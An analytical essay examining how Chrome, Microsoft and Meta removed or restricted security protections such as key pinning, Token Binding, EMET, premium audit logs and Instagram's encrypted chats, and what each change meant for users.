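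Certificate Transparency detects a forged certificate but doesn't block it. A browser with the right pins rejects the forgery at the first attempt. With Certificate Transparency, the forgery works until monitoring software raises an alarm, the site's owner persuades the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, and browsers receive the revocation. One critic doubted that anybody would check the logs on behalf of a small site. Yoav Weiss, who gave the third approval, shared some of this concern. He wasn't sure that owners could realistically be expected to call authorities they didn't know, and thought that tools for automatic revocation would have made the loss of pinning easier to accept.

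Certificate Transparency can cover every public website, while pinning gave stronger protection to a few hundred popular ones and put others at risk. Replacing pinning with Certificate Transparency was probably good for the web as a whole, but a site with expert staff and determined attackers could reasonably see it as a loss.

When Palmer wrote, Chrome did not yet require proof of logging for every certificate, so he recommended that sites use the Expect-CT header in the meantime to tell browsers to require that proof. Mistakes were easier to fix than with pinning because a site's owner could supply the missing proof without replacing the certificate.

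By July 2022 Expect-CT was no longer needed as a transitional measure, and Stark (2022) proposed removing it in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. Chrome now required certificate logging for all public websites, whether or not they sent the header, and certificate authorities were handling the details. About 6% of requests still carried Expect-CT, a lot by Chrome's standards, but Stark expected most of that to come from a few large providers. Two API owners approved the removal within three days and nobody on the mailing list objected. Stark scheduled it for Chrome 107.

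Expect-CT was far more widely used than HPKP but much easier to give up, because its usage figures counted servers that were still sending an instruction that no longer changed anything.

### Token Binding and the stolen cookie

After someone logs in, a website usually sends their browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser returns with each later request. The site checks the password and any second factor only at login. Anyone who copies the cookie can therefore send it from another computer, and the site will treat them as the user.

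Token Binding tied the cookie to a pair of cryptographic keys. The browser kept the private key and proved to the site that it held it, so a thief who copied only the cookie couldn't use it. Calif's *A history of device bound cookies* traces the idea to Channel ID, an earlier Chrome feature in which the browser used a key to identify itself while setting up an encrypted connection.

Chrome's engineers built Token Binding but never turned it on by default, and for over two years it was available only through an experimental setting. *Intent to Remove* (Harper, 2018) announced its removal on 1 August and reported that Chrome had attempted Token Binding on less than 0.01% of encrypted web requests.

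Brian Campbell of Ping Identity, a company that builds login systems, replied that the figure was a poor measure of demand. He said ordinary users had no reason to know about the setting, and that one of Token Binding's merits was that they would never need to. Harper agreed and explained that he had included the figure to estimate how much the removal would break. His main reasons for removing Token Binding were its small security benefit, the amount of work it took to maintain and the risk of compatibility problems. For example, it interfered with browser extensions and with tools that developers use to inspect and repeat web requests.

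Harper's conclusion that the benefit was small depended on which threats he counted. Supporters most often mentioned malware on the user's computer, but he considered that "outside the scope of Chrome's threat model", the set of attacks that Chrome's engineers try to stop. The remaining threats were malicious scripts in web pages, against which he thought Chrome had better defences, and rogue extensions, which could use a bound cookie from inside the browser.

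Thirteen people argued on the list that month for keeping Token Binding, several of them from companies that planned to use it. There was no vote for them to influence, because Chrome can remove a feature it has never turned on by default without the API owners' approval. In October 2018 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published *Token Binding over HTTP* (Popov, Nystroem and colleagues, 2018) as a proposed standard. Harper was one of its five authors.

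Chrome's engineers were also retiring Channel ID. The same month, Fergal Daly noted on the list that the approvals for that removal had referred to Token Binding, and asked whether they were still valid if Token Binding was being removed too. Nobody on the thread answered. When someone asked for an update in May 2020, David Waite of Ping Identity complained that the removal had blindsided companies and that Chrome had made no effort to solve their problem another way. Tom Jones was glad to see both features gone and called them hacks.

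### The return of device-bound cookies

In April 2024 Google announced a new attempt, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), now motivated mainly by malware. According to Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*, criminals were using malware to copy cookies from people's browsers and selling access to the accounts. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because the theft happened after login.

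Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* describes how the system works. When a user logs in, the browser creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key in the computer's security chip, and sends the public key to the site. The site then issues a short-lived cookie. To renew it before it expires, the browser must prove that it still has the private key. If cookies last ten minutes, a thief who copies one at noon loses access by 12:10, unless malware keeps working from the victim's computer.

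The chip is a point in favour of the 2018 decision. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write that software alone can't reliably stop malware from taking cookies on any operating system. A private key in an ordinary file would be exposed to the same malware. Even in 2024, Google expected only about half of desktop users to have suitable hardware, and the share was presumably lower in 2018. DBSC is also easier to add to a site, since most requests still use normal cookies.

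Still, Chrome's engineers didn't have to drop the goal for years. They could have kept working on a better design after rejecting Token Binding, and the public notice offered only partial substitutes. Critics had identified the right threat in 2018, and Harper's estimate of the benefit was low largely because he had left that threat out.

Chrome rolled out DBSC quickly in 2026. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), from Chrome's feature tracker, listed version 145 for the desktop launch, starting with Windows. Reviewers at the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, had warned that suiting the design to its first adopters made it harder to adapt later, but Chrome's engineers went ahead. *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (Google, 2026) announced that the protection was on by default by late May for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. Neither users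 nor administrators can turn it off. *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* (Belfiore, 2026) reported DBSC's extension to Macs in August.

Websites outside Google have only begun to adopt Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). Helme's company, Report URI, offered DBSC to 1% of logins in July and to all of them from 1 September. Three weeks later, it protected 67.7% of active sessions, according to *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026). Helme doubted that any users had noticed. Most Report URI users are security professionals and developers, so the share may differ on other sites.

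That figure is a share of sessions on a single site, while Token Binding's 0.01% is a share of requests across the web. Even so, most of the gap surely comes from the default, since users had to find an experimental setting to turn on Token Binding, while DBSC needed only a supported browser and a site that offered it.

DBSC still had problems in the autumn. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes early bugs that caused random logouts, including two that silently turned a protected session back into an ordinary one. In November the web-hosting company Vercel was introducing DBSC slowly because of special cases in its login system. Only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported it then, according to *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (Zorz, 2026). Google reports a significant fall in session theft where DBSC is active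 but has given no figure, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

### EMET and its replacement in Windows

Microsoft released the Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit, or EMET, in 2009. At the time, new versions of Windows came out only every three or four years, and large companies could take years more to install them. EMET was a free stopgap that added new defences to existing systems.

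EMET made flaws in programs harder to exploit, including flaws that nobody had yet fixed, but it didn't repair them. One defence stops a program from running data as if it were code, which makes it harder for attackers to run instructions hidden in a document. Another moves a program's parts around in memory so that attackers can't predict where to find them. An administrator could apply such defences to a particular program even if its developer had done nothing to support them.

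When Microsoft explained in November 2016 why it was retiring EMET, it didn't mention low use (*EMET*, 2016). Attackers could find published ways around EMET's defences, many of them trivial. The tool also hooked into Windows in ways Windows wasn't designed for, which caused slowdowns and reliability problems. It had fallen behind newer attacks, and customers had asked for its protections to become part of Windows. After customers objected to the original end date of 27 January 2017, Microsoft moved it to 31 July 2018.

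These are good reasons to replace a safeguard, and published bypasses are evidence that it prevents less harm than it used to. But Microsoft also stated that Windows 10 already had "all of the mitigation features that EMET administrators have come to rely on". Will Dormann disputed this on behalf of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. His *Windows 10 Cannot Protect Insecure Applications Like EMET Can* (2016) explained that Windows 10 supported many defences, but some worked only if developers had built their programs to use them.

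Microsoft itself hadn't done this for every part of Office 2010. Dormann listed 15 protections that EMET could apply to individual programs. In an update the same day, he acknowledged that the latest Windows 10 could apply four of them, though an administrator had to calculate a value for each program and enter it in the system's settings database. The missing protections mattered most for old software that its makers no longer fixed. Dormann advised people to upgrade to Windows 10 and install EMET as well.

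Microsoft later filled most of the gap. Microsoft's *Moving Beyond EMET II* (August 2017) announced Exploit Guard, a set of protections inside Windows 10. It included the two things customers had requested most often, a simple settings screen and a way to protect old programs, along with a test mode and a tool for converting EMET settings. Microsoft wrote that Windows 10 matched EMET after the addition of five protections for old programs. If so, Dormann was right that it did not match EMET in 2016.

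The timing worked out well for most people who kept Windows 10 up to date. EMET would not run on versions after 1703, according to the Microsoft support page quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Clarifies EMET Plans* (2017). The next version, released in October 2017, introduced Exploit Guard. But the article also reported trouble with EMET on version 1703, released that April, so some users may have spent about six months without either.

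### Who had a replacement, and who noticed

| Protection | End | Replacement at that point | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key pinning | Removed from Chrome in January 2019 | Certificate Transparency | It detects forged certificates but doesn't block them |
| Token Binding | Removal announced in August 2018, before any launch by default | Partial substitutes only | Most sites had no equivalent in Chrome until 2026 |
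| EMET | Support ended in July 2018 | Exploit Guard, on Windows 10 | Users of older Windows versions had to upgrade |

Nearly everyone who noticed these gaps was a specialist. A person whose account is taken over with a stolen cookie cannot tell that Token Binding might have prevented it, and will probably blame the website or themselves. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how much harm the missing protection would have prevented.

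Some of the largest websites had less reason to object to the removal of key pinning, because Chrome's engineers planned to keep a built-in list of pins for Google, Facebook, Twitter, Dropbox and a few others until Chrome required Certificate Transparency for every public certificate. Ryan Sleevi, a Chrome engineer, didn't want to add new sites to the list. Rick Byers, one of the API owners, was uneasy about this arrangement because Chrome promises in its principles not to give Google's own sites special treatment, but he approved the removal and left the question for later.

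EMET's users gained the most by objecting. Microsoft extended support by 18 months and provided a replacement with the features they had asked for. Many of these users were businesses that paid for Windows, whereas the engineers defending Token Binding weren't paying for Chrome. That fits the prediction that companies respond to customers they could lose. The outcomes may also differ because Microsoft had already decided to move EMET's protections into Windows, while Chrome's engineers doubted that Token Binding was worth having.

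## Microsoft's cloud audit logs

Until 2024, Microsoft generally gave only customers on its most expensive plans a record of which emails someone had opened. In the spring of 2023, hackers linked to China got into the mailboxes of senior American officials. The US State Department detected the break-in because it had paid for that record, and few, if any, of the other victims had. This case differs from the earlier ones because Microsoft hadn't removed a safeguard, but its customers on cheaper plans were in much the same position as if it had.

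### What the log records

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, can write an entry called MailItemsAccessed in a customer's audit log when a person or program accesses messages in a mailbox. Microsoft's guidance for investigators distinguishes two kinds of access. In a "sync", desktop Outlook copies a whole folder to a computer. Because this can involve a huge number of messages, the service writes one entry for the folder, and investigators have to assume that an intruder took everything in it. A "bind" is access to a single message. The service records the message's identifier and groups all binds from a two-minute period into one entry. Entries also show the internet address and program used.

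Suppose an intruder opens 40 messages in a web browser within two minutes. The investigator finds one log entry with 40 identifiers, and can look up each message to see whether it held sensitive data, such as medical records. Without the entry, the organisation may know only that someone got in, and would have to treat the whole mailbox as stolen. Some regulators could then fine the organisation unless it can prove that sensitive data stayed private.

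Microsoft's auditing product, Purview Audit, came in two versions. The Premium version, which included MailItemsAccessed, was part of the E5 plan for companies and the G5 plan for governments. The cheaper E3 and G3 plans included the Standard version, which recorded many other actions but not MailItemsAccessed. The log is bulky, which gave Microsoft one reason to charge extra for it. Another was that the customers who wanted such detail tended to be large organisations with security teams and the money to pay for it.

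### How the State Department caught Storm-0558

Microsoft calls the hacking group Storm-0558. The fullest account of what the group did is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyber incidents.

The group first got into email accounts on 15 May 2023. The State Department had a G5 licence, and its security staff had used the MailItemsAccessed log to list the applications that normally opened the department's mailboxes. They had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for anything unusual. On 15 June they noticed something odd, and the next day the alert went off several times. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. By 19 June they knew that an intruder had accessed six accounts,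 including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

Microsoft then traced the group to 21 other organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and cut off its access on 24 June. Microsoft's early public estimate was "approximately 25 organizations", but the Board counted 22. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, stated that the agencies knew of no other log that would have detected the activity.

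The Commerce Department had no G5 licence and learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been breached. Microsoft first dated the group's data theft to 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft switched on the premium log for the department but couldn't hand over earlier entries, because it had never collected them for a customer without the licence. It shared some information from its internal monitoring, but the Board found that the gaps kept Commerce from fully assessing the damage. The British victims lacked the log too, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

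Other customers could not easily rule themselves out. Microsoft advised examining logs from April 2021 to June 2023, according to Wes Miller, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2023). He noted that customers on E3 could no longer look back before June 2023, and those on E5 could go back only to September 2022. Even E5, the more expensive plan, therefore covered about a third of the period.

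The State Department's licence also helped 21 other organisations, which learned of their intruder after the department had paid for the log and read it. The Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail and that smaller ones would find it difficult, so most victims would probably have missed the break-in even if they had all had the log. But they could have used it afterwards to find out what the group had accessed.

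### From premium to standard

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had objected to paid logs well before the intrusion. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Concurs with CISA, Expands Audit Capabilities in Purview Product* recounts a 2022 speech in which Bob Lord, an adviser at the agency, called security features "customer rights" and said, "They're not luxury goods." After the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers entered federal networks through another company's software, CISA had also warned about Microsoft's 90-day limit, which meant that older evidence was unlikely to have survived.

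Microsoft disclosed the Storm-0558 intrusion on 11 July 2023. The next day, CISA and the FBI urged organisations to turn on the premium log, which for many meant buying a more expensive plan. The advice drew attention to the price, and critics accused Microsoft of charging a "logging tax", Bracken reported in *Microsoft Relents, Offers Free Critical Logging to All 365 Customers*. On 19 July, Microsoft promised Standard customers detailed email access logs and more than 30 other types of log data at no additional cost, in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. It also doubled their default log retention from 90 days to 180.

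Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had criticised Microsoft after the attack, told Cybersecurity Dive that the change was "better late than never". He argued that the company's growing security business gave it an incentive "to deliver insecure products and upsell them on cybersecurity add-ons". He also wanted the government to use its power as a buyer to require security features as standard in its contracts.

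CISA's director, Jen Easterly, gave a calmer account, saying the agency and Microsoft had worked on the change for over a year. Both accounts can be true. A year of talks may well have settled which logs to release, but the announcement came eight days after Microsoft disclosed the attack, and it's hard to believe that was a coincidence. Use of the log can't have changed much in those eight days, but charging for it now looked much worse for Microsoft, which fits the prediction that a paid safeguard becomes free when an incident makes charging embarrassing.

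Microsoft took much longer to deliver the changes than to decide on them. Standard log entries created from 17 October 2023 were kept for 180 days, while older ones still expired after 90. In September 2023, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2023) reported that, according to Microsoft, E3 customers wouldn't see MailItemsAccessed until the summer of 2024. Federal agencies were the first to get the expanded logs. In February 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that all agencies using Purview Audit would get them, whatever plan they had.

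For everyone else, the rollout ended in June 2024 according to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), though a Microsoft notice gave mid-September as the planned end of the standard release. Customers therefore waited up to about a year for a feature that Microsoft already sold. Part of the delay was technical. In the post *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook* (2024), Microsoft security specialist Casey Kahsen explained that the company was working in phases to monitor the load on its systems.

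The new Standard logs cover email that users send, email that someone accesses, and activity in the chat program Teams. They can also include what people search for in mailboxes and in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, which helps show what an intruder was looking for. Kahsen called the two search logs critical, but Microsoft left them off by default.

The default mattered even more for small companies. CISA noted in its January 2025 playbook that Microsoft's three Business plans included auditing but didn't yet turn it on by default, though Microsoft planned to change this. A small company that never opened its audit settings could therefore have no log, even though its plan included one.

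### The Review Board and the federal logging rules

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It wrote that the practice of selling detailed logs as an extra "should stop." It recommended a minimum standard for the cloud industry, under which cloud companies would log all access to a customer's business data, including their own access, let the customer see the logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months. Microsoft's 180-day retention period roughly meets the six-month minimum. The requirement to log all access is harder to meet, because the Board found that neither Microsoft nor its rivals logged access to every type of critical business data.

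The Board found that Microsoft also lacked logs it needed itself, so the company couldn't establish how or when the group had stolen the key it used to get in. Microsoft didn't have to pay a licence fee for those logs, so price can't be the only reason that organisations keep too few. People also tend to put off work whose value appears only after a disaster.

In August 2021, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered American federal agencies to keep logs, in memorandum M-21-31. According to PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-21-31*, many agencies had been unable to tell investigators of the SolarWinds attack what had happened on their networks. The memorandum required agencies to keep Microsoft audit logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, which is slower to search. Microsoft's free 180 days covered about a fifth of those 30 months, so agencies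 relying on the free period would have to copy their logs elsewhere or pay Microsoft to keep them longer.

The order to keep logs was nearly two years old when Storm-0558 attacked, but the Commerce Department still didn't have the log it needed. Evidently, not every agency had bought the premium logs in response to the order.

In May 2026 OMB withdrew the order. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) gave agencies more freedom to decide what to log, with the aims of "minimizing red tape and containing costs". Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) explains that agencies must now write plans built around monitoring events as they happen and investigating threats. GovCIO Media's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security* reports that many federal security leaders had found the 2021 rules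 costly and hard to carry out. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reports that at least one analyst feared the change would have harmful results.

Choosing logs by risk makes sense if agencies can predict which systems attackers will target. The SolarWinds attack is a reason to doubt that they can, because the attackers got in through software the agencies trusted.

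### The lost logs of September 2024

On 2 September 2024, Microsoft's engineers were fixing a fault in the service that collects logs when they caused another, which stopped some of the company's monitoring programs from uploading data properly. Microsoft told customers that the problem lasted until 19 September, as Business Insider first reported. CISO2CISO, citing Microsoft's review of the incident, said it lasted until as late as 3 October for some services.

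The gaps affected Purview, Defender for Cloud, Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which companies use to watch for attacks. Microsoft described the data as "partially incomplete" and told Cybersecurity Dive that it had informed every affected customer. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont replied that he knew of two customers who had lost data and heard nothing.

Microsoft noticed the fault fairly soon. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* dates the company's first detection to 5 September. But customers had little chance of noticing on their own, because a log with missing entries looks like the log of a quiet fortnight. When email stops working, by contrast, users complain within minutes. Customers also can't easily find out whether an intruder took advantage of the gap, because the evidence would have been in the missing entries.

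Something similar happened with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) found that for at least four weeks in 2025, Copilot Studio failed to record some changes that administrators made to agents. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it, but by March 2026 two of the four event types were again sometimes missing. A company can catch such failures by regularly performing a known action and checking that it appears in the log, but few organisations have someone who looks at the log when nothing is wrong.

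### What is free and what costs extra in 2026

"Free" here means included in a plan the customer already pays for. The table summarises Microsoft's comparison of the two versions.

| | Audit (Standard) | Audit (Premium) |
|---|---|---|
| MailItemsAccessed | Yes, on by default with E3 | Yes, with the message's sensitivity label |
| Default retention | 180 days | One year for sign-ins, email and stored files; 180 days for other activity |
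| Longer retention | None from Microsoft, but customers can export their logs | Up to one year, or ten years with another licence for each user |
| Speed of export to other software | Baseline | About twice as fast for large customers |

Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises on software licences, lists one package that includes the Premium version at $12 per user per month on top of E3. A company with 1,000 employees would pay an extra $144,000 a year to cover everyone. Even for Premium customers, the ten-year policy doesn't apply to entries that Microsoft created before the customer set it up.

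Redmond (2026) reports in *Microsoft to Retire Search-UnifiedAuditLog Cmdlet in 2027* that Microsoft has released a newer interface for searching the audit log and will retire the main search command in October 2027. The log entries will remain, but administrators will have to rewrite any scripts that use the old command. Microsoft's own instructions for investigating a compromised mailbox use that command at every search step.

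### Should customers have to pay?

The best argument for charging is that logs cost money to keep and few customers read them, so it seems fair to charge those who do. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* pointed out that extending retention from 90 to 180 days might affect 100 million accounts, each needing more storage and more computing power for searches. Customers bear some of the cost too. Kahsen warned agencies that the new logs could increase the data flowing into their own security software up to tenfold, and advised them to budget for it.

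Within days of public criticism, Microsoft promised to provide the logs at no extra charge, and it delivered them over the following year or so. This suggests that it could afford the cost. The cost wasn't necessarily trivial, since the company may have judged that refusing would hurt it more.

Low sales are weak evidence that customers don't need the log. An organisation without it may never learn that someone read its email, so it can go on believing that it was right not to buy. A homeowner without fire insurance, by contrast, can see a fire. The usual objection to charging for the log, that buyers can't know in advance whether they will need it, isn't enough by itself, because it applies equally to fire insurance.

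Buying the log for only a few people has a similar problem. Redress Compliance estimates that between 5% and 20% of employees at its clients needed the Premium version, which would reduce the bill for the 1,000-person company to between $7,200 and $28,800. But when MailItemsAccessed was a premium feature, a customer buying it for only some employees would have had to guess whose mailbox an attacker wanted. At the State Department, the targets included staff who happened to be working on a particular trip.

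Microsoft now records email access for everyone on E3 and above and charges for longer storage, which avoids most of this problem. The Board objected to charging for the basic evidence, but accepted that many customers would still have to buy tools to analyse their logs. Redress Compliance reports that in the incidents it reviewed, the period investigators needed almost always fell within 180 days. That is reassuring, but the incidents came from one consultancy's clients, and such a sample is less likely to include an intrusion that nobody discovers for a year. An organisation on the Standard version that learns in December of a break-in the previous May will have no entries from that month unless it saved its own copy, because Microsoft will have deleted the last of them in November.

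## Encrypted chats on Instagram and local processing on Alexa

In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that kept voice recordings from leaving some of its Alexa speakers. In May 2026 Meta removed end-to-end encrypted chats from Instagram. Both companies pointed out that few people used the option, but they had also decided who could have it and how users turned it on.

### What Meta promised and what Instagram got

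End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message can't read it, so it can't hand the contents to advertisers, hackers or the police.

Standard encryption, which Gmail uses, protects a message on its way to the company's servers but lets the company read it there. Most Instagram messages have always worked this way.

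Meta first tried end-to-end encryption on Messenger, Facebook's chat service. Meta's *Building end-to-end security for Messenger* (2023) dates it to 2016, when it was an optional feature called Secret Conversations. In 2019 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pledged to bring it to messaging on Facebook and Instagram, under the slogan "the future is private".

Instagram began a small opt-in test of encrypted chats in 2021. In February 2022, Meta extended it to adults in Ukraine and Russia, according to a company statement that Social Media Today quoted. That August, Meta promised in *Testing End-to-End Encrypted Backups and More on Messenger* (2022) to add more countries and group chats, and repeated its goal of encrypting personal messages by default worldwide in 2023. Messenger began encrypting them by default that year, but encryption stayed optional on Instagram.

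Encrypted chat was also awkward to use. Instagram's help page described the feature as "only available in some areas" and listed five steps for starting an encrypted chat: open the inbox, begin a new message, tap a lock, choose the people, and tap "Chat". The new chat started empty and appeared separately from any existing conversation with the same people. Users had to repeat the five steps for each conversation they wanted to encrypt.

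Guiding Tech's *How to use end-to-end encryption on Instagram* listed further limits. Encrypted chats didn't work with professional accounts, and they weren't available on desktop computers when the article was written. Some people didn't have the option to turn encryption on. *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (Wicho, 2026) includes a screenshot of a Spanish account's settings without it.

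In March 2026 Meta updated a support page to say that encrypted messaging on Instagram would end after 8 May. The BBC's *Instagram privacy tech is turned off today* reported that Meta made no public announcement, but 9to5Google's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption for Instagram DMs soon* reported that a pop-up in the app alerted users. People with encrypted chats would get instructions for downloading them. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* noted that Meta had not explained what would happen to chats that nobody downloaded.

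Instagram's optional encrypted chats ended worldwide on 8 May. Gioino (2026), in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*, wrote that Instagram would be able to read people's messages "again", but nothing changed that day for people who had never turned encryption on. The bigger loss was Meta's plan to encrypt everyone's messages by default, which it had now abandoned.

### Why opt-in features get little use

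Meta said the reason was that "very few people" had turned on encryption for their direct messages. It added that anyone who wanted encryption could use WhatsApp, which Meta also owns.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) replied that few people used the feature because it was opt-in, and that few knew how to turn it on. Writing for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online services' terms, Sifaoui made the same argument and added that Meta had offered the feature only in some regions. The Global Encryption Coalition, whose members include Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, accepted that adoption was low but saw this as a reason to make encryption the default.

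The usage rate of an opt-in feature is roughly the share of users who can get it, times the share of those who know about it, times the share of those who want it enough to turn it on. Suppose 20% of users can get a feature, 10% of them have heard of it, and 25% of that group turn it on. The usage rate is then 0.5%, even though one in four of the people who knew they could turn it on did so. If users have to turn the feature on separately for each chat, and each of these people does so for one conversation in ten, it might protect about 0.05% of conversations.

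But the company would also see a rate of 0.5% if everyone had access to the feature and knew about it, but only one person in 200 cared, so it can't tell the two cases apart from usage alone.

The critics' comparison with WhatsApp has a similar weakness. WhatsApp has encrypted messages by default since 2016, so nearly all its users have encryption, including people who have never thought about it. This shows that people will accept encryption when it takes no effort, but not how many of them would miss it. EFF and Open Terms Archive are right that low opt-in rates are poor evidence of low demand, but they haven't shown that demand on Instagram was high.

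Meta's point about WhatsApp deserves more attention than its point about usage. People who care a lot about private messages had probably already moved their sensitive conversations to WhatsApp or Signal. If so, few of those still chatting on Instagram would have wanted encrypted chats even with a better design, and most of them would have lost little when Meta removed the option.

WhatsApp is a good substitute only if the other person will move there too. EFF argued that Meta should protect people on whichever of its apps they use. In a statement published by the Internet Society, the coalition pointed out that groups helping survivors of domestic violence have long recommended encrypted messaging for personal safety. *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety* argued that the removal meaningfully changes how safe Instagram is for survivors. They may be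 a tiny share of its users, but a leaked message could harm them far more than it would harm most people.

Opt-in design also makes a feature easier to remove later, because few people were using it and so few complain or leave. Sifaoui observed that Meta had to do little more than issue a spokesperson's statement to drop encryption from Instagram, whereas removing it from WhatsApp would be politically difficult.

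### Other motives for the removal

Meta may have dropped the feature to save engineers the work of building and maintaining a difficult system for a small number of users. EFF thought the company had given up on the technical challenge of encrypting Instagram by default. There are no public figures for what the feature cost.

Internal documents from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought against Meta provide much better evidence that the company knew encryption would reduce its ability to detect abuse. According to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, a February 2019 briefing document estimated that if Messenger had been encrypted the year before, Meta's reports of child nudity and sexual exploitation images would have fallen from 18.4 million to 6.4 million, a drop of 65%.

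A later version of the document estimated that Meta would have been unable to send data proactively to law enforcement in 600 child exploitation cases and 1,454 sextortion cases, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures. As Zuckerberg was preparing his announcement, Monika Bickert, Meta's head of content policy, wrote, "We are about to do a bad thing as a company."

These documents show that senior staff had serious objections seven years before the removal, but not that the objections caused it. Meta still encrypted Messenger in 2023 and kept that encryption when it removed Instagram's.

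The argument that legal pressure played a part rests mostly on timing. A jury heard the first part of the New Mexico case between 2 February and 24 March 2026, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). *Meta Encrypted Messages At Expense Of Safety, Jury Hears* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that on 24 February an executive from the American clearing house for child-exploitation reports testified that Meta had encrypted messages over the organisation's objections. Meta posted its Instagram notice about three weeks later, during the trial. The jury then imposed $375 million in penalties for misleading young users about the platforms' risks.

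*Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) reported that on 30 April the state asked the court to order far-reaching changes, including the removal of end-to-end encryption for users under 18. By then Meta had already announced that it would remove the feature. *Instagram removes message encryption* (Big Brother Watch, 2026) repeated the British privacy group's worry that Meta was "caving to government pressure". That is plausible, since a company on trial for endangering children has a good reason to drop a feature that the other side is using against it. But a New Mexico court has power only over accounts in New Mexico, and Meta removed the feature everywhere. The child safety lawsuits that more than 40 state attorneys general have filed against Meta might partly explain why it went beyond New Mexico.

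The Take It Down Act, a federal law, is a less convincing explanation for the removal. From 19 May 2026, eleven days after the removal, it required platforms to delete nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Brian Long, who runs the security company Adaptive Security, told Fortune that encryption made such content harder to police. But the 48 hours start with a request, and people in Meta's encrypted chats can report messages to the company. Messenger and WhatsApp also stayed encrypted after the deadline, so Meta evidently didn't think the law ruled out encryption.

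Some critics suspected that Meta wanted the data. Victoria Baines, a professor of IT at Gresham College in London, told the BBC that messages can be extremely valuable for training AI models and that social media companies use people's communications to target advertising. PPC Land's *Instagram is killing its end-to-end encrypted chats* pointed to Meta's newer messaging products for businesses, such as promotional campaigns on Messenger, which require Meta to see messaging activity.

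There is little evidence for this motive. Instagram has said that it doesn't use direct messages to train AI. In December 2025 Meta disclosed that people's interactions with its AI tools in private conversations may inform advertising, but that is different from reading messages between friends. If very few people used encrypted chats, opening them to Meta adds very little data. A commercial motive makes more sense as a reason to abandon encryption by default, because that keeps billions of ordinary messages readable.

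### The child-safety case

End-to-end encryption keeps outsiders from reading users' messages, but it also prevents Meta from scanning them for images of child abuse or signs that an adult is grooming a child. Removing encryption could therefore make the public safer overall if it prevents more harm than it causes.

Child-safety groups think encrypted chats are most dangerous on social networks, because an offender can find a child there and then move to a private chat. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, made the same argument internally in 2019, writing that Facebook let paedophiles find children through its web of connections, "with easy transition to Messenger", while WhatsApp did not make it easy to meet new people. She expected the harm from encrypting Messenger to be far worse than anything the company had seen on WhatsApp.

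Evidence at the trial supported the first half of her argument. According to an internal document from 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers". In 2020 an employee wrote that 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke Meta's rules came from a feature that suggested people to connect with.

The British children's charity NSPCC told the BBC it was "really pleased" with the removal. The Internet Watch Foundation argued in *Tik Tok's bold step puts children's safety before the rush* that encryption lets companies claim they can't be responsible for preventing abuse because they can't see it. TikTok has never offered end-to-end encryption for direct messages. The company told Fortune this makes its platform undesirable to people who want to share illegal material.

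The child-safety argument can hold even if few people used the feature. People with crimes to hide have a strong reason to find a setting that most users overlook, so the feature could have carried a disproportionate amount of abuse. Political dissidents and people hiding from violent partners also have a strong reason to find it. Outsiders can't tell which group was larger without knowing who turned the feature on.

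It is also uncertain how much good the extra scanning will do. The commander of New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children testified that most of the reports it received from Meta were "junk tips". About 75% of Meta's reports in the state required a warrant before officers could open them, because nobody at the company had looked at the contents. Other reports were clearly useful. An agent in the same unit described receiving dozens each month about the sextortion of New Mexico victims on Instagram.

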